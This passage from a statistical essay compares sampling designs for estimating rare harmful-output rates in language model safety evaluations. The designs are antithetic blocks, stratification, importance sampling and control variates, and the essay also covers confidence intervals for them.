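| 1 block of 1,000 | 0.285 | none | none |

The narrowest interval comes from 50 blocks of 20. With only ten blocks, the interval is already wider than with independent prompts, even though the estimate is more accurate.

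An interval can have correct coverage even with few blocks. Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread a set of points evenly over a cube and randomize the set as a whole, so each set is in effect one large block. The survey *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) describes simulations by L'Ecuyer and colleagues with 5, 10, 20 or 30 independent sets. They tested three kinds of interval in 2,400 cases and counted a failure when the coverage of a 95% interval was clearly below 94%. The Student's t interval failed in three cases, all with five sets. The percentile bootstrap, which resamples the observed averages and takes the interval from percentiles of the results, failed in 1,689.

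Those averages were probably more symmetric than the failure counts of blocks, which are strongly skewed when failures are rare. Owen gives an approximate formula for the effect of skewness on the t interval. If failures are rare and the number per block roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the formula implies that the coverage of a 95% interval is about 23/m percentage points too low, where m is the expected number of failures in the whole evaluation. With ten expected failures, coverage would be about 92.7%, regardless of how the prompts are divided into blocks. The formula is for continuous outcomes, but a direct calculation for 500 ideal pairs at p = 1% gives nearly the same coverage, 92.8%.

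The ordinary interval has the same weakness. With 300 independent prompts and p = 1%, the tester expects only three failures, and the interval covers the true rate about 80% of the time.

### Two ways the ordinary interval goes wrong

If a tester uses the ordinary interval on blocks with variance ratio r, the interval has the wrong width by a factor of √r. In a large sample, its actual coverage is

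2Φ(1.96/√r) − 1,

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Design at p = 1% | Variance ratio | Actual coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal blocks of 50 | 0.51 | 99.4% |
| Ideal blocks of 20 | 0.81 | 97.1% |
| Ideal pairs | 0.99 | 95.1% |
| Independent prompts | 1 | 95% |
| Pairs with ρ = 0.49 | 1.49 | 89% |
| Pairs with ρ = 1 | 2 | 83% |
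| Blocks of 20 that share a role-play frame | 4.6 | 64% |

An interval that treats paired outputs as independent is wider than necessary when the dependence is negative, so it doesn't reflect the precision gained by pairing. It is too narrow when the dependence is positive. With ρ = 1, about one interval in six misses the true rate, instead of one in twenty.

The block-level interval corrects both errors when there are enough blocks, but it can also be unreliable if a few blocks contain most of the failures. In the last row of the table, one frame in twenty is dangerous. With 50 blocks, there is an 8% chance that none uses the dangerous frame, in which case the tester sees no failures and the interval has zero width.

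The tester should choose the formula before seeing the results, because calculating both intervals and reporting the narrower one favours intervals that are too narrow by chance.

### What a pilot can show

When failures are rare, a small pilot usually provides too little data to confirm that the pairs offset each other and justify a narrower interval. At a failure rate of p = 1%, 10,000 independent pairs contain one double failure on average, while the best possible pairing produces none. Even a pilot of 10,000 pairs with no double failures is weak evidence of negative dependence, because independent pairs would give the same result 37% of the time.

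To reduce that chance to 5%, the pilot needs about 3/p² pairs. At p = 1%, confirming a 1% reduction in variance takes 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 prompts. At the 5.7% rate Gray Swan recorded for Gemini 4 Neon, the pilot needs about 920 pairs, and at 20% it needs 74.

Larger blocks are easier to check because they can prevent more coincidences, meaning two or more failures in the same block. At p = 1%, a block of 20 independent prompts has a 1.7% chance of a coincidence. If 177 blocks (3,540 prompts) contain none, we can reject independence at the 5% level. This calculation assumes an ideal design that prevents every coincidence, and a design that only halves their number would take far more prompts to confirm.

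Comparing S² with its value under independence is no quicker. Even if the block rates were normally distributed, S² from 50 blocks would have a relative error of about 20%, as large as the reduction that ideal blocks of 20 achieve. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* warns that when estimates are usually accurate but occasionally far off, a variance estimated from few replicates is more likely to be too low than too high. Testers will therefore typically overestimate the reduction.

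Strong positive dependence is much easier to detect. If both members of a pair always fail together, 500 pairs at p = 1% contain five double failures on average, compared with 0.05 for independent pairs. The chance of seeing at least one is over 99%, and it is still 92% if half of all failing prompts have a failing partner. Milder dependence can go unnoticed. If a tenth of failing prompts have a failing partner, the variance rises by 9%, but 500 pairs have a 39% chance of containing a double failure.

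A pilot can therefore help a tester avoid a bad pairing, but at low failure rates it cannot justify a narrower interval. Only the design or the block-level variance of the full evaluation can justify one.

### No failures in 300 prompts

Neither the ordinary formula nor the block formula works when the tester sees no failures. Every block rate is zero, so S is zero and the interval collapses to a point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this as one reason not to use intervals based on the central limit theorem in small evaluations.

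A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate p. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 300 independent prompts, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.994%. If the prompts instead form ideal pairs or blocks, meaning that no group ever contains more than one failure, a group of k prompts has no failures with probability 1 − kp. For 150 pairs, (1 − 2p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.989%. For 15 blocks of 20, (1 − 20p)¹⁵ = 0.05 gives 0.905%.

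The lower figures are valid only if the tester knows from the design that no block can contain two failures. The data can't establish this, because an evaluation with no failures gives no evidence about whether failures occur in the same block.

The ordinary bound of 0.99% needs a weaker condition. It stays valid if a block is no more likely to be free of failures than the same number of independent prompts:

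P(no failures in a block) ≤ (1 − p)ᵈ.

For pairs, this is equivalent to a correlation of zero or below. For larger blocks, checking the correlation isn't enough. Suppose a block of three prompts has no failures 25% of the time and exactly two failures otherwise, with each pair of prompts equally likely to be the two that fail. Then p is 50% and any two outcomes are uncorrelated, so the variance ratio is exactly 1. But the block has no failures 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for three independent prompts.

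A block with one independently drawn prompt from each of d equally common topics always meets the condition. The probability of no failures in the block is the product of the topics' success rates, which is never larger than the dth power of their average. A tester using this design can therefore report the ordinary bound without knowing which topics are dangerous.

A tester who knows nothing about the dependence inside blocks can still compute a valid bound. A block has no failures only if its first prompt doesn't fail, so P(no failures in a block) is at most 1 − p. The resulting bound is the same as if each block were a single prompt.

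| What the tester knows about the blocks | 150 pairs | 15 blocks of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| They never contain more than one failure | 0.99% | 0.91% |
| They are free of failures no more often than independent prompts | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Nothing | 1.98% | 18.1% |

For blocks of 20, the best case lowers the bound by less than 0.1 percentage points, while assuming nothing about the dependence raises it by 17 points.

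### Advice for small evaluations and how it applies to blocks

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which contains every rate p that satisfies

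|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n].

The Wilson interval uses the variance implied by each candidate rate instead of the variance implied by the estimate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. For ten failures in 1,000 independent prompts, it runs from 0.54% to 1.83%, compared with 0.38% to 1.62% for the ordinary interval. Another option, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees the stated coverage but tends to be conservative, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

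These methods assume independent yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't automatically apply to blocks. If the design guarantees at most one failure per block, each block is a yes-or-no outcome. A tester who finds a failure in 10 of 50 blocks of 20 prompts can compute the Wilson interval for 10 out of 50 and divide both ends by 20, which gives 0.56% to 1.65%. A single block with two failures would disprove the guarantee.

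Without a guarantee, a rough alternative is to divide n by the estimated variance ratio before computing the Wilson interval. For the 500 pairs with one double failure, the ratio is about 1.19, so n falls from 1,000 to 837 and the interval widens to 0.52%–1.93%. When the estimated ratio is below 1 but is based on only a few failures, leaving n unchanged is safer.

For groups of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct coverage at every sample size they tried. In this model, each group has its own success rate, and the questions in a group are independent once that rate is fixed. The covariance between two questions in the same group is therefore the variance of the group rates, which can't be negative. The model suits prompts that share a template, but it can't represent the negative covariance in an antithetic block or narrow the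 interval to reflect it.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere, which agrees with the results for quasi-Monte Carlo. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For blocked prompts, the minimum would be 15 blocks, however many prompts they contain. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) gives 15 as a typical number of replicates for a t interval and widens the interval by a safety factor.

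Arawjo also warns against treating a language model's verdicts as correct, since even a judge that agrees closely with people can produce false findings. The same caution applies to blocks. If a judge wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless responses as harmful, it inflates the estimate of a true 1% rate by about half a percentage point. No interval in this section accounts for that error, which is far larger than any reduction in sampling error that pairing could achieve at that rate.

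### The cost of guaranteed coverage

All the t intervals above rely on approximations. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2025) studies intervals with guaranteed coverage for any number of blocks. These intervals require only that every block rate lies between 0 and 1.

One method is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, block by block, that a candidate rate is wrong. If the candidate is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever exceeds 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval contains every candidate rate at which the money never exceeds 20 dollars. The tester has to apply the method to whole blocks because the first result in an antithetic pair changes the probability of the second, which would make bets on single prompts unfair.

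The guarantee makes blocks much less attractive. When there are many blocks, the margin approaches

√[2σ² log(2/α)/B] + log(2/α)/(3B),

where σ² is the variance of a block rate and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The second term depends only on the number of blocks, so it grows when the tester combines prompts into fewer observations. At p = 1%, the formula gives a margin of 0.98 points for 1,000 independent prompts, 1.10 for 500 ideal pairs and 3.2 for 50 ideal blocks of 20. Even perfect pairing therefore widens this kind of interval. If the design guarantees at most one failure per block, the block rate can't exceed 1/20, and rescaling the method to that range reduces the margin for blocks of 20 to 0.89 points.

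Jain and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If larger blocks reduce the variance only in proportion to their size, as they do when prompts are independent, the block size that minimizes the margin is 1. Larger blocks are worthwhile when the variance falls faster than that, but the best size remains small. In their example of a yes-or-no outcome with a single boundary and a rate of one third, the best size is 8 for a budget of 1,024 evaluations. In their simulations, intervals based on the central limit theorem were narrower than the betting intervals 99.6% of the time, but they lack the betting intervals' guarantee.

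## What the same information gains in other sampling methods

Balanced blocks treat all topics alike, even when the tester suspects that one is dangerous. Sending more prompts to that topic and then correcting for the imbalance can narrow the interval far more than any antithetic design.

In the example with twenty equally common topics, the model fails on 20% of prompts in one topic and never in the others, so p is 1%. If the tester draws all 1,000 prompts from the dangerous topic, they multiply the observed failure rate by 1/20, the topic's share of the target distribution. The resulting estimate has about 4% of the variance it would have with independent prompts, and the standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.06 percentage points.

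However, this estimate assumes that the other 19 topics never fail. If they fail 0.5% of the time, the true rate is about 1.48%, but a typical 95% interval would run from 0.88% to 1.12%. It is safer to send 500 prompts to the suspected topic and spread the other 500 evenly over the rest. The table gives variance ratios for 1,000 prompts.

| Design | Only the suspected topic fails | The others also fail 0.5% of the time | The tester suspects the wrong topic |
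|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from two different topics | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Balanced blocks of 20 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Half to the suspected topic | 0.08 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| All to the suspected topic | 0.04 | misses a third of p | estimates zero |

The 0.08 describes only the suspected topic's contribution to p, which has a margin of about 0.18 points. Concentrating prompts on that topic makes it harder to rule out failures on the others. If the other 500 prompts produce no failures, the model could still fail on up to 0.6% of prompts from the other topics, which would add up to 0.57 points to p. With 1,000 independent prompts, about 950 would come from those topics, and if none produced a failure, that limit would be 0.30 points.

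### Stratified sampling

In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the target distribution into groups, called strata, and decides in advance how many prompts to draw from each. If group j makes up a share Wⱼ of the distribution, has failure rate pⱼ and receives nⱼ prompts, the estimate is Σ Wⱼp̂ⱼ and its variance is

Σ Wⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ.

The tester has to know each group's share and be able to draw prompts from that group. If each group receives prompts in proportion to its share, the variance becomes Σ Wⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/n. *Variance reduction* (Owen, 2018) describes this as removing the variance between groups and leaving the variance within them, so proportional allocation never has higher variance than independent sampling.

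Balanced blocks over known topics are a form of stratified sampling. Fifty blocks with one prompt from each of twenty topics contain exactly 50 prompts per topic, and the ratio of 0.81 is the share of variance that lies within topics. When blocks are large and few, treating the design as stratified lets the tester estimate the variance within each topic directly instead of relying on a few block averages.

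Strata can also come from a score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used an automatic judge's scores to decide which responses people should label. They sorted the responses into ten bins by score, sampled a quarter of the responses in proportion to bin size, and compared the result with the average of all the human labels. Binning reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% on three sets of human preferences, and by more than half for at least ten of 19 question-answering systems. Stratification helps more when outcomes are common, and these outcomes were far more common than harmful outputs usually are.

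Very fine strata make a confidence interval hard to estimate, because a single observation in a stratum gives little information about the variation within it. To address this, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, ran each of 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. The resulting intervals had guaranteed coverage, and their median width was 30.6% smaller than that of intervals from 1,100 runs chosen uniformly at random. The gain depends on repeated runs mostly agreeing, and the intervals were for the score on a fixed set of planned runs.

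### How many prompts each group should get

The variance is lowest when nⱼ is proportional to Wⱼ√[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)], a rule known as *Neyman allocation*. If the model fails on only one topic, the rule assigns every prompt to that topic, which gives the variance ratio of 0.04 in the table. If the model also fails 0.5% of the time on the other topics, the best share of prompts for the dangerous topic drops from 100% to 23%, and the variance ratio rises to 0.52.

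The rule depends on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, estimates the variances from a pilot on 5% of each group. This is risky when failures are rare. In a topic with a 1% failure rate, a pilot of 50 prompts finds no failures 61% of the time, in which case the estimated variance is zero and the rule would send no more prompts to that topic. *TS-Neyman* (2026) reduces the danger of committing too early by accounting for how uncertain each variance estimate still is.

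Liu, Zou and colleagues show that a poor guess can increase the error. When they used the judge's confidence to set the number of labels per bin, the error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for another. In that system's top bin, the judge was almost certain that the cited evidence supported the answers, so the rule cut the number of labels from 25 to five. People judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. A harm classifier that is wrongly confident about a group of prompts could increase the error in the same way.

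Making the judge's probabilities less extreme lowered the error in 20 of 27 cases, while making them more extreme raised it in 26. Learning the allocation from a pilot and then moving it partway toward the judge's allocation helped for 17 of the 19 systems. But ordinary 95% intervals that reused the pilot labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot results had influenced which labels came next.

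### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws prompts from a different distribution Q, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. The estimate is the average of w(xᵢ)Yᵢ, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the weight used earlier to correct for rewritten prompts. As before, Q must be able to produce every prompt that can fail.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance ratio has a simple form. Let w̄ be the average weight of failures as they occur under the target distribution. Then the ratio is

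(w̄ − p)/(1 − p).

Drawing every prompt from the one failing topic gives w̄ = 1/20 and a ratio of 0.04. If a coin flip decides whether each prompt comes from that topic or from the others, w̄ is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.09. This is slightly worse than the 0.08 from fixing the split at 500 prompts each.

The gain from importance sampling doesn't disappear as failures become rarer, unlike the gain from pairs or blocks. In the earlier example, an input value occurs in 5% of prompts and 82% of failures. A balanced design keeps that value in exactly 5% of the sampled prompts, but importance sampling lets the tester raise its share to 33%, the best choice for this example.

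| Failure rate p | Variance ratio, share held at 5% | Variance ratio, share raised to 33% with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.38 |

Importance sampling and a balanced design are about equally good at a failure rate of 5%. At 0.1%, the same knowledge reduces the variance by 62% with importance sampling and by about 1% with a balanced design.

### Extreme weights and missed failures

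A poor proposal can be much worse than independent sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimates the small probability that a simulated software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Making every task four times longer on average produced plenty of late projects, but one of the 10,000 simulations carried 43% of the total weight. The weights were so uneven that the sample gave about as much information as five equally weighted observations. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date gave a variance about 1,200 times lower than ordinary sampling.

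Long texts are especially prone to extreme weights because a text's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. Owen cites a result that the sample size required for a general outcome is roughly the exponential of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the proposal. If each token adds 0.05 to the divergence, a 200-token response has a divergence of 10, and the tester needs about 22,000 samples.

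*Defensive mixing* limits the weights. The tester draws a fraction α of the sample from the target distribution and the rest from the proposal, and computes every weight from the mixture, so no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = ½, the variance can at most roughly double.

A proposal can also miss some of the failures. In another of Owen's examples, failures occur in two separate regions. An adaptive method that moves the proposal toward the failures it has already found converged on one region and underestimated the probability by about half. The error can't be detected from the weights, because the sample contains nothing from the other region. Defensive mixing makes the estimate unbiased, but a small sample may still contain no failures from the missed region.

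For this reason, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses importance sampling only as a check. Its main estimate comes from measuring failures in an altered version of the model that fails more often, then extrapolating back to the original, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. Importance sampling on the same responses doesn't need that assumption, but it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

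### Measured savings from importance sampling

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. They sampled from the less safe version of the tested model mentioned earlier, which was close enough to the original to keep the weights manageable. Across five open models, estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and they report overall savings of 10 to 20 times. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 weighted responses. At that probability, 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful output 95% of the time.

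The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful output in 10,000 ordinary responses, so it doesn't show how well the method works for the rarest failures. It also counted only the final sample for each request, not the work of building and choosing the modified model. The method requires access to the model's weights. Judge errors affect the weighted estimate too.

These savings apply to h(x), the failure probability of one prompt, and the saving for p can be smaller. Knowing h(x) exactly for every sampled prompt would remove all of the variance in the diffuse case, where every prompt fails 1% of the time, but only half of it in the concentrated case, where 2% of prompts fail half the time. The other half comes from the choice of prompts.

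Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to the prompts generated from their arithmetic templates. They started with every slot value equally likely and, over ten rounds, shifted each slot's distribution toward the values that appeared in failures. They then mixed in 10% to 50% of the original distribution as a safeguard. At best, this reduced the number of model runs needed for a 99% interval of the same width by a factor of 156, counting the runs used for learning.

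That figure comes from one template with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, when a majority vote over 16 answers decided each outcome. With a vote over four answers, the saving on the same template was only 6%. No other combination of template and model exceeded a factor of about 17, and on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time there was almost no gain. The savings also assume the sample sizes that turned out to be best in hindsight. Majority voting removes most response variation, so a test that counts single harmful responses would probably gain less.

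In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate responses with the original model instead of a separate proposal. They periodically move the budget toward unfinished responses that look more likely to become harmful. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

### Control variates

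A *control variate* is a quantity that correlates with the outcome and whose average is already known. Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a risk score s, and the average score over the target distribution is μ. If the sampled prompts have an unusually high average score s̄, the observed failure rate Ȳ is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

p̂ = Ȳ − β(s̄ − μ).

The best β is Cov(Y, s)/Var(s), and the variance ratio is then 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between outcome and score. The tester needs to know μ, but doesn't have to change how the prompts are drawn. Estimating β from the same sample adds a small bias, usually negligible in large samples.

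*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimates how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, using a judge model's verdicts as the control variate. Existing judges reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.2%. Fine-tuning a judge on earlier human labels increased the reduction to 24.8% on one dataset and 12.6% on another. The reduction equals ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, so a tester can predict it from a small number of human labels.

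For rare failures, the gain depends on whether the score rates the prompt or the response. If a classifier flags 5% of prompts and those prompts contain 82% of failures, ρ² is only 1.2% at a failure rate of 0.1%, which equals the gain from holding the flagged share constant. A score for the response can do much better. At a failure rate of 1%, a cheap judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would reduce the number of expensive verdicts needed by 42%. But the tester still has to generate and score many responses to learn the judge's average, so the method doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

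### One risk ranking used three ways

In the earlier example of a prompt bank, half the prompts fail 40% of the time and the rest never fail. The tester has a risk ranking of the prompts, which may be wrong. The table compares pairing prompts of opposite rank, stratifying by sampling equally from the four quarters of the ranking, and using the rank as a control variate.

| Where the ranking puts the risky prompts | Opposite pairs | Four strata | Control variate |
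|---|---|---|---|
| All in one half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 80% in one half, 20% in the other | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Evenly throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All in the top and bottom quarters | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Stratification reduces the variance as much as pairing does when the ranking is good, and still reduces it when the ranking puts risky prompts at both ends. The control variate is slightly weaker here because it assumes risk rises linearly with rank.

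Correcting the estimate with the judge's scores adds little once the responses have been sorted into bins by those scores. In experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues, the correction reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38% when there were no bins. With ten bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1% to 5% across all the datasets.

### The case for antithetic designs

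Antithetic sampling needs no density ratios, which is useful when the tester can draw prompts but can't calculate their probabilities, as with real traffic. This is less useful for topics, where the ratio is just the topic's true share divided by its share of the sample. It is also little advantage for a model's responses, because coupling them requires the model's token probabilities, as calculating a density ratio would.

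Antithetic designs also give every outcome the same weight, so no single failure can dominate the estimate, but the worst pairing doubles the variance. Importance sampling that mixes the proposal half and half with the target distribution (α = ½) has almost the same worst case and a much better best case. At p = 1%, ideal pairs reduce the variance by 1%, while a perfect proposal in this mixture reduces it by 99%.

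The claim that antithetic designs suit rates near one half is much better supported. Such rates are common for over-refusal on difficult harmless prompts and for attack success on weakly protected models. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time in half the topics and 20% in the other half. Pairing a topic from each half gives a variance ratio of 0.64. The best importance sampling over topics achieves only 0.80, because successes are already common and unequal weights add variance. But balanced blocks also give 0.64, and they don't require the tester to know which topics are vulnerable.

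A tester can combine antithetic sampling with the other methods, as long as each removes a different part of the variance. Owen explains that a control variate helps antithetic pairs only if its even part correlates with the even part of the outcome, because pairing has already removed the odd parts. Pairing within strata can speed up convergence for smooth outcomes, but a harmful-or-harmless verdict isn't smooth.

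Pairing is more promising when combined with importance sampling, which raises the failure rate in the sample to a level where pairing can help. In the twenty-topic example, drawing every prompt from the dangerous topic raises the failure rate from 1% to 20%. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, ideal pairs within that topic would reduce the variance by another 25%, from 0.04 to 0.03 times that of independent prompts drawn from all twenty topics. If every prompt in the topic has the same 20% chance of producing a failure, pairing prompts does not reduce the variance further.

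*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines two of these methods by dividing a classifier's predictions into strata and using importance weights within each one. It proves that, under mild conditions, the combination has a lower mean squared error than either method alone. No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have added antithetic prompts to such a design and measured the effect on estimates of a harmful-output rate.
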